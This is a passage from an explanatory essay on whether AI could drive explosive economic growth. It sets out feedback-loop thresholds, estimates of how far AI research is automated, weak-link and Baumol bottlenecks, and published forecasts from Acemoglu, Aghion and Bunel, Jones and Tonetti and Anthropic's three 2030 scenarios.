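In the formula, a 1 percent rise in the amount of AI labour raises effort in software research by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS/βS percent more efficient. The same computers can then do that much more AI work. Better chips add another fH/βH percent. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop.

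In the economic feedback loop, more AI labour raises output, which pays for more computers. A 1 percent increase in AI labour raises output by fY percent because AI does some of the work in production, and raises it further because AI improves technology elsewhere in the economy. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the extra capital that better technology brings, as in the Solow model. If the two loops together then add more than 1 percent to AI labour, every increase leads to a larger one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states this condition in money terms: a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

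With the values in the table, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

For growth to accelerate, AI would need to do more than 1/7.54, or about 13 percent, of the work if it does the same share everywhere. If it does only software and hardware research, it would need to do 17 percent of each. If it does only hardware research, it would need to do 20 percent. Hardware matters most because a βH of 0.2 means that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes chips 5 percent better.

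If AI did all software research and nothing else, the left side would equal exactly one, which is the borderline case. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The left side is then about 1.33, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation starts from this level of automation and does not predict when AI will reach it. They also find that bottlenecks would not overturn the result if automation advanced fast enough.

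The six years also depend on how fast each round of improvement can happen. Ord points out that a singularity requires the time needed to design, build and use a better system to shrink towards zero. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the second one year and the third six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If no round could take less than a month, only six would fit. With such a minimum, growth could still accelerate enormously but would never reach a singularity.

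Some rounds are much longer than others. By Ord's estimates, people or AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, while training a better model takes months and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. More realistically, then, progress might accelerate at first, continue at a fast but constant rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out. The simulated date is better evidence that the loops can be strong than of what the economy would look like six years after automation.

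### How firm are the thresholds?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of the returns to software research. Each estimate is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which equals 1/βS. The central estimates include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges around the vision and language estimates run from 0.4 to 3.6.

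The comparable figure for hardware is 5, because the efficiency of chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them. Trammell and Korinek warn that this assumes no help from other industries, but chipmakers have relied on advances in fields such as optics, chemistry and software. If half the progress came from elsewhere, the return to hardware research itself would be 2.5.

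The table shows how the thresholds change. Each is the share of work that AI would have to exceed.

| Software return | Hardware return | All work | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 percent | 17 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.4 | 5 | 14 percent | 19 percent | 20 percent |
| 3.6 | 5 | 10 percent | 12 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20 percent | 29 percent | 40 percent |
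| 1 | 1 | 28 percent | 50 percent | Impossible |
| 0.4 | 1 | 34 percent | 71 percent | Impossible |

The low thresholds depend mostly on the hardware return. Raising the software return from 0.4 to 3.6 changes the threshold for all work by only a few percentage points, while lowering the hardware return from 5 to 1 more than doubles it. A threshold of 28 percent would still be well short of full automation.

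Software matters more in the simulated case, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else. Growth accelerates if the software return is above 0.67 with a hardware return of 5, or above 0.87 with a hardware return of 1. The chess estimate of 0.83 would be enough with the higher hardware return but not with the lower one.

Past automation gives another reason for caution. If the shares in the formula include research tasks that computers took over decades ago, some fields might have passed 13 percent long ago, yet growth has not accelerated. Perhaps the formula should count only the tasks that people still do. Or human work may limit progress more than an elasticity of one implies, which would make the real thresholds higher.

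Growth also may not speed up noticeably at first after passing a threshold. If the left side is 1.01, each round of improvement is only slightly larger than the one before, and other changes in the economy could easily hide the acceleration.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, divides AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Tadepalli's model holds the number of computers and human researchers fixed to test whether improvements in software alone could keep accelerating AI progress.

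To make growth accelerate, AI would have to both become more efficient and learn to do more tasks. Suppose AI can do 90 of 100 essential tasks. If it became a thousand times more efficient, people would still have to do the other ten, which would take as long as before. If AI instead learned to do all 100 tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers would have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour would not grow.

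For growth to accelerate, therefore, efficiency and the upper limit that the remaining human tasks place on research must each more than double when cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, barely enough for growth to accelerate. The acceleration would be far weaker than a sudden explosion, because at that value each further doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5 percent, for example from 20 to 21 percent a year.

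Capability has an estimated return of 3.45, based on time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to better software. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research that still needs people.

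In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, both tests passed in 49 percent, and only efficiency fell short in another 37 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Measuring efficiency more accurately would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than measuring anything else in the model.

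The calculation holds the number of computers fixed, so it leaves out the economic feedback loop, and more investment and better chips could make acceleration easier. It also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, which could make acceleration harder. An explosion in software would affect GDP only once AI was also doing useful work in the rest of the economy.

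### How much AI research do machines already do?

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task. According to Tadepalli, it weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

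METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, mostly in software.

Neither figure can replace fS in the formula, because fS measures how much software research would increase with more AI labour but no more people. If a person has to choose a project's direction and check the results, running a thousand more copies of Claude could just leave that person with more work waiting. Anthropic's figure counts work that Claude leads under supervision, so it probably overstates what AI could do without more human time. It may also leave out some of AI's contribution to projects that people lead. Weighting tasks by staff time is another problem,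 because the tasks that take the most time don't necessarily contribute the most to progress. Anthropic published only totals, so other researchers can't apply different weights.

METR's figure is a length of time, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't show how much research consists of shorter tasks. The AI also still fails half of the time on tasks of that length. Tadepalli has to assume a pattern of task lengths to turn time horizons into a rate of automation, and even then can estimate only how fast the human share shrinks, not how large it is now.

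Even if fS were 26 percent across the whole industry, AI would also have to do about 15 percent of hardware research to pass the threshold, assuming no automation elsewhere. Hardware research has five times the weight of software research in the formula, but Anthropic's and METR's figures are mostly about software, so they give little indication of how close AI is to doing that much hardware research.

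## What could hold growth back even if AI is very capable?

AI could be very capable and still raise growth only moderately if some essential work still needed people. Machines would make many things almost free, but total output would depend on the work they could not do. In a 2026 simulation that starts from the pace of past automation, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. People who expect much faster growth mostly dispute the simulation's pace of automation. For incomes to grow by 10 percent a year in the same model, machines would have to take over human tasks about four times as fast as they have since 1950.

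### What becomes cheap shrinks as a share of spending

The last section's low thresholds for accelerating growth are based on the assumption that plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. How far it can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much buyers change their mix of two things when relative prices change. Suppose the price of one task halves compared with another. At an elasticity of one, buyers use twice as much of the cheaper task relative to the other, so the share of spending on each stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 41 percent more, so their spending on it falls by 29 percent relative to the other task. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, so a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses would still need nurses.

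Growth could also be held back by Baumol's cost disease, which the American economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Suppose factory workers become twice as productive and their wages double. Barbers give no more haircuts a day, but their wages have to rise too, or they would leave for the factory. Haircuts become more expensive compared with factory goods, and if people keep buying both, a growing share of spending goes to haircuts. Fast-improving industries therefore shrink as a share of the economy, and their progress adds less to total growth. If machine-made output grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, GDP grows by 15.5 percent when machine-made goods are half of spending, but by only 3.9 percent when they are a tenth.

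Computers have followed this pattern since 2000. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The share had risen in the late 1990s, presumably because firms were finding new uses for computers faster than prices fell, so the share of income spent on a technology can grow for years before it shrinks.

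### The weak-link formula

A weak link is a task that production cannot do without, and whose slow improvement limits total output. Conversable Economist quotes Jones' example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost everything else on board worked. In an economy, the effect is easiest to calculate at an elasticity of 0.5:

output = 1 / ((1 − s) / N + s / M)

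Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI takes over, M is the amount of those tasks and N is the amount of all other tasks. M, N and output all start at one. Travel times work the same way. If a trip takes an hour by train and an hour on foot, a train ten times as fast cuts it from 120 minutes to 66, and an infinitely fast train cuts it to 60. If AI's tasks are half of GDP, ten times as much of them raises output by 82 percent, and an unlimited amount only doubles it. After the tenfold increase, AI's tasks receive 9 percent of spending, down from half.

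Even if AI made one input to production, M, unlimited, output would rise only to a finite multiple of its old level if the other inputs stayed fixed and were hard to replace with M. If the elasticity of substitution between M and the other inputs, σ, is below one, that multiple is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is M's initial share of income. When σ is 1/2, the multiple is 1/(1 − s).

| Tasks that become unlimited, as a share of GDP | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
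|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the United States about 2 percent richer if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Most of the gain from automation comes from the last tasks. Output doubles when machines take over the first half of GDP, and doubles again when their share goes from 90 to 95 percent. Jones therefore expects the large gains to arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back output.

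The formula holds the other tasks constant, so it understates the gain if displaced workers move into them. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and machines each earn a third of GDP, and AI takes over all the cognitive work. If all the displaced workers moved into other jobs, doubling the labour there, GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19 percent, at an elasticity of 0.3. How many could move depends on which tasks remain. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes research on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Fewer people qualify for an occupation when machines take over its simpler tasks, because the work left is specialised, and more people qualify when machines take over the harder tasks.

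The formula limits how much richer AI could make an economy, not how quickly it could get there.

### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti built a model of the American economy in which either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. The switch itself brings almost no gain, because firms switch as soon as the two costs are equal. The gain comes later, since machines improve faster than people. If the cost of using a machine falls by 3.6 percent a year compared with the cost of a worker, the task costs half as much after about 19 years. In the model,

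TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Total factor productivity in American business grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, which is roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Nearly all of that growth came from machines improving faster than people.

There are no official statistics on how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and summarises them. For each sector, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

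In the next counterfactual, machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that their share of income fell almost to zero, and improving those machines further would have added little to growth.

The 87 percent figure is sensitive to assumptions. It falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also changed between drafts. The February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the advantage of machines at 5 points or more, and the March version put it at 3 or more. Markus'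 Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that both economists gave in February, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. Automation probably mattered a great deal, but nobody can yet say whether it accounts for half of productivity growth or nearly all of it.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. In this version, machines help produce ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. One simulation starts from the past pace of automation across American business, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

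| | Past pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7 percent | About 4 percent |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Almost 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income around 2060 | 13 percent above trend | Infinite |

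The faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate. Its growth explodes only if machines eventually do all or nearly all tasks. If people always had to do 3 percent of tasks, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. At the past pace of automation, growth would look the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually did every task or people always had to do some, so growth figures could not show which future the economy was heading for.

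Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, which the paper calls Φ. It is approximately

Φ = (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. At the past pace, Φ is just below that threshold, at 0.98 using the formula, (0.5 + 1.7 / 0.7) / 3, and 0.95 in the full model. Growth in this simulation would eventually climb to 19 percent a year, but that would take far longer than a century. With an elasticity of 0.5 in the formula, Φ rises to 1.3, and growth would explode in the very long run even in this slow scenario.

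The evidence does not settle which elasticity is right. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, which they argue must be lower because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks machines do. Another draft of their paper, which the blog Bayesian Investor discussed in July 2026, uses 0.2, and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in its fastest scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which Jones wrote with Korinek and others, uses 0.5 and notes that some estimates are above one.

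### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but not the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have bet money on this view. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Growth would have to average 4.7 percent a year to make people twice as rich by then, and 16.6 percent to make them ten times as rich.

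They accept that standard growth models can produce an explosion. In practice, they argue, double-digit growth needs five things at once:

1. Machines take over work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-enabled cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
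5. Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Physical work could hold growth back because robots are still too expensive for most of it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings such as warehouses. These tasks take up 34 percent of working hours. But robots can compete with people on cost in only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Prices could fall faster if AI designed better robots or if factories made many more of them. Firms have also been slow to use AI in office work, which does not need robots. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that adoption is growing rapidly but that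 most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Baumol's cost disease is a problem for the second assumption. People may want some things from other people even when a machine could provide them. *Take the messy job* describes a book by three economists who expect the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, to survive AI (Owens, 2026). *What will remain for people to do* adds that customers may prefer a human for some services and that some decisions seem to require a person's moral judgment. People could also keep the tasks at which machines have the smallest advantage, even if machines were better at everything.

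People could end up spending most of their money on human work even if they could live well without that work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1 more. Each additional machine-made good is worth less than the one before, so its price falls. As machines multiply and the amount of human work stays fixed, the share of spending on human work approaches 100 percent. GDP growth would then slow almost to a halt, although people would own vastly more than today. This result holds only if people have enough machine-made goods fairly soon. If AI kept inventing new kinds of goods, as industry has since the eighteenth century, spending on them could stay high for much longer.

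Land, energy and minerals can be weak links too. The world uses energy at roughly one ten-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. If output grew by 30 percent a year and energy use kept pace, energy use would equal incoming sunlight after about 35 years. That limit would not prevent a decade of such growth, but by the end of the decade the world would need 14 times as much energy per year as today and would have to build the power stations to supply it.

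The third assumption concerns an old fear that workers who lose their wages cannot buy what the machines make. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that full automation would push a mass-market economy into decline. However, the money from selling output is always income to somebody. If wages fall, profits rise, and demand falls short only if the owners neither spend nor invest their profits. They might do neither if they expected too few customers. Imas did not find this possibility in the papers behind published growth forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues say their model leaves it out.

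Firms are investing now, but investment does not always raise a country's GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has by itself raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the investment is spent on imports. That spending raises output in the countries that make the equipment.

Cyberattacks look like a smaller obstacle. According to International Business Times' *AI Is Looking To Supercharge America's Productivity* (2026), a single major AI-related disruption could cost the United States between $11 billion and $85 billion. Even the higher figure is less than 0.3 percent of American GDP, so it would take about 35 such incidents to cancel a year of 10 percent growth. But an attack on a weak link could cost much more. Jones points out that damage to one link can stop a whole chain, for example if somebody used AI to hack the financial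 system. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) covers an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, that also raises concerns about hospitals.

Research also has weak links, which matter for the fifth assumption. *Interesting shallow round up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a scientist who has to summarise papers and then pipette fluids into test tubes. If AI does the summaries instantly, the next paper still has to wait for the pipetting. Similarly, if AI suggested hypotheses faster than laboratories could test them, testing would become the bottleneck. Science could still speed up, but by much less than the supply of hypotheses.

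Korinek and colleagues find that automating research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in all three of their scenarios for 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation and stops in 2030.

Their most extreme scenario still reaches GDP growth of 15 percent a year in 2030, when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Double-digit growth therefore does not require the fifth assumption, at least for a few years, and Moll and Imas are too strict in saying that all five must hold. Occasional cyberattacks would not prevent it either. The first two assumptions matter most, because without automation across the economy, or without continued spending on what machines make, the work still left to humans would soon limit a burst of growth.

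### Could fast automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Critics of the weak-link view mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but expect AI to remove them quickly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task, whereas real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. The objection is reasonable because the remaining human tasks would take a growing share of spending. But firms already have a strong reason to save labour in care and construction, and a large reward does not guarantee that they will find a way to do it.

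Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment instead of population. This would change less than it seems to, because a digital worker that can do a task is already a machine in the model. The effect depends on how many tasks digital workers can do. His suggestion to let AI make people more productive could matter more. The model assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, and that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year. If AI made nurses and electricians much more productive without replacing them, the bottleneck tasks would improve faster. Coey has not built a model with these changes, and acknowledges that suggesting them is much easier.

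Others have modelled rapid automation and found rapid growth. In the default simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. These results are consistent with the weak-link formula. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would only double if AI took over tasks worth half of GDP, but if that happened within five years, growth would average 15 percent a year over that period. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out.

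Such growth would continue only if machines kept taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a prediction that automated AI engineers would eventually end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will be able to do general physical labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that economic growth will be at least 30 percent by 2040. After that, the weak links would mostly be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

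Jones and Tonetti's model makes it possible to compare the two sides. When machines' share of income is steady, and leaving other productivity changes aside,

growth of income per person = improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)

The table uses their figure of 0.5 percent a year for how fast people improve, and shows what share of the remaining human tasks machines would have to take over each year.

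| Growth of income per person | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 percent | 3.2 percent | 2.8 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 7.6 percent | 6.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 30 percent | 24 percent | 21 percent | 15 percent |

ChatGPT estimates that the actual rate was 1.7 percent a year across American business from 1950 to 2023, and 4.2 percent in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017. At an elasticity of 0.3, machines would have to halve the remaining human work about every ten years for growth of 10 percent, and about every three years for growth of 30 percent.

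The choice of elasticity changes the required rate by a factor of about 1.6, which is much less than the disagreement over how fast automation will be. Optimists extrapolate from the rapid growth of METR's time horizons, which mostly measure software work. Sceptics extrapolate from the record of the whole economy, which includes physical work. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before, which is close to the historical pace of automation. If AI can make robotics advance as fast as software, the weak-link argument becomes much weaker. Otherwise, growth could stay in single digits even if cognitive work becomes almost free.

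## How much growth do economic models predict for the next decade?

Published estimates of AI's effect on annual growth over the next decade range from less than 0.1 percentage points to well over 10. Many of the models use nearly the same formula. Their results differ mainly because economists enter different figures for how much work AI will do, how soon, and how much it will save. A single 2026 model published by Anthropic covers most of the range. Depending on the inputs, it projects that American GDP in 2030 will be 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

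### From single tasks to the whole economy

The usual starting point is Hulten's theorem, which the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP = share of GDP affected × cost saving

Suppose reviewing contracts makes up 2 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 30 percent. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.6 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.6 percent. For a given saving, TFP rises by the same amount whether AI replaces lawyers or helps them work faster.

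The elasticity of substitution hardly matters for small cost savings. Firms will use a little more of the cheaper task, but this gains them almost nothing because they had already adjusted their mix until an extra dollar bought as much output in one task as in another. The elasticity matters for large savings. If it is below one, the cheaper task's share of spending shrinks, and the formula overstates the gain. The error is modest in the cases below. For the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 14 percent and the full model gives 13.

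Hulten's theorem covers only savings on work the economy already does, so it leaves out new products and faster research. It also gives the gain in TFP, and GDP normally rises by more than that because higher productivity makes further investment worthwhile, as in the Solow model.

### Two answers from one formula

Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in 2024. He started from ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. These tasks make up about 20 percent of GDP. He then assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23 percent of them within ten years, which brings the affected share to 4.6 percent of GDP.

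To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, in which AI raised the productivity of analysts by 40 percent and of customer service staff by 14 percent. He treated the average, 27 percent, as a cut in labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. The gain in TFP is 4.6 percent of 14.4 percent, or 0.66 percent over the decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

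Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table compares the inputs, based on the comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows what Acemoglu's ten-year gain would be with only that input changed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's gain with this input changed |
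|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could speed up | 20 percent | 60 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23 percent | 50 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Saving on labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 0.7 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | – |

The share of tasks that AI could speed up makes the largest difference, and Aghion and Bunel's figure for it is the weaker one. It comes from a study that rated the abilities people need at work, and it measures a share of tasks, not of GDP. Two studies that rated tasks one by one found 18.5 and 19.9 percent.

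Aghion and Bunel have a stronger objection to Acemoglu's 23 percent. That figure comes from a study of computer vision and describes what was profitable at the prices of the time. Using it for a decade assumes AI won't get cheaper over that period. They point out that computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, which would raise the profitable share to about half within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent.

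To estimate the saving on labour costs, they added a third experiment, in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow. Keeping the first input at 20 percent and using their figures for the rest gives a gain of 2.3 percent over ten years, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. Their own estimates range from 0.07 points a year with the lowest published inputs to 1.24 with the highest.

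Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. This comparison assumes that AI will matter about as much as those technologies did, which is uncertain. Under either method, they expect automating production to boost growth only until the whole economy has adopted AI. Productivity would then stay at a higher level but stop growing faster than before. Only automated research could raise growth permanently, and they did not try to estimate that effect.

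Other estimates of this kind mostly fall between the two. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, allowing for differences between industries in how useful AI is and how fast firms adopt it. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, added up the gains in 65 American industries and estimated up to 0.9 points, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services.

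### How the 2024 inputs have aged

The ratings behind Acemoglu's 20 percent date from 2023, long before AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Korinek and colleagues, whose model Anthropic published in September 2026, use a measure of the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude substantially. By late 2025, that share was 14 percent, with half weight given to use that only assists a worker and tasks with little use excluded. Actual use had therefore reached more than two-thirds of the share Acemoglu considered possible for the decade.

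But people don't use AI every time they do such a task. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and only for part of their work. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that by mid-2026 AI was involved in 10 percent of the work it could affect. That is 1.4 percent of all work, compared with the 4.6 percent Acemoglu expected after ten years. Given a cost saving close to Acemoglu's, Hulten's theorem implies that AI had already raised TFP by about 0.25 percent in roughly two years, more than a third of the gain he predicted for the decade.

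The saving per task has changed least. Korinek and colleagues read the field trials as showing productivity gains of roughly 35 to 57 percent, which would cut costs by 26 to 36 percent. An estimate based on conversations with Claude implies that people work almost five times as fast with AI. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, reports that usage data of this kind imply 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. People probably turn to AI where it helps most, so such data likely overstate the gain on an average task.

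Acemoglu has another reason to expect little growth from AI. He separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers (AI Frontiers, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). He argues that AI can only learn to imitate the average person on hard tasks, because nobody can readily tell whether they were done well. Korinek thinks difficulty is a continuous scale and that AI keeps progressing to harder tasks. If Acemoglu is right, the early gains came from easy tasks, and further gains will come more slowly. Even so, his estimate now looks too low, because it leaves so little room for AI use to grow over the next eight years.

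### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in people's expectations of how powerful AI will become. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The model's inputs are public, and anyone can change them in an online version.

Five inputs describe AI. The table gives their values in 2030, next to the starting point in mid-2026.

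| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 14 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 10 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35 to 57 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
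| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI. From 1.4 percent in mid-2026, it rises by 2030 to 4 percent in the modest scenario (doubling every 2.3 years), 12 percent in the substantial one (doubling every 14 months) and 30 percent in the extreme one (doubling every nine or ten months). Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios.

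The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks AI doesn't do limit the gains from those it does. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. The results for the start of 2030 are as follows.

| Result | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
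| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
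| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, GDP would be $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices. The growth rates are for total GDP, and growth per worker would be about 0.3 percentage points lower because the labour force grows too.

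Most of the extra GDP comes from investment. In the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the logarithm of the productivity gain). Because machines take over work from people, firms need more machines, and the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the larger stock adds roughly another 5 percent to GDP.

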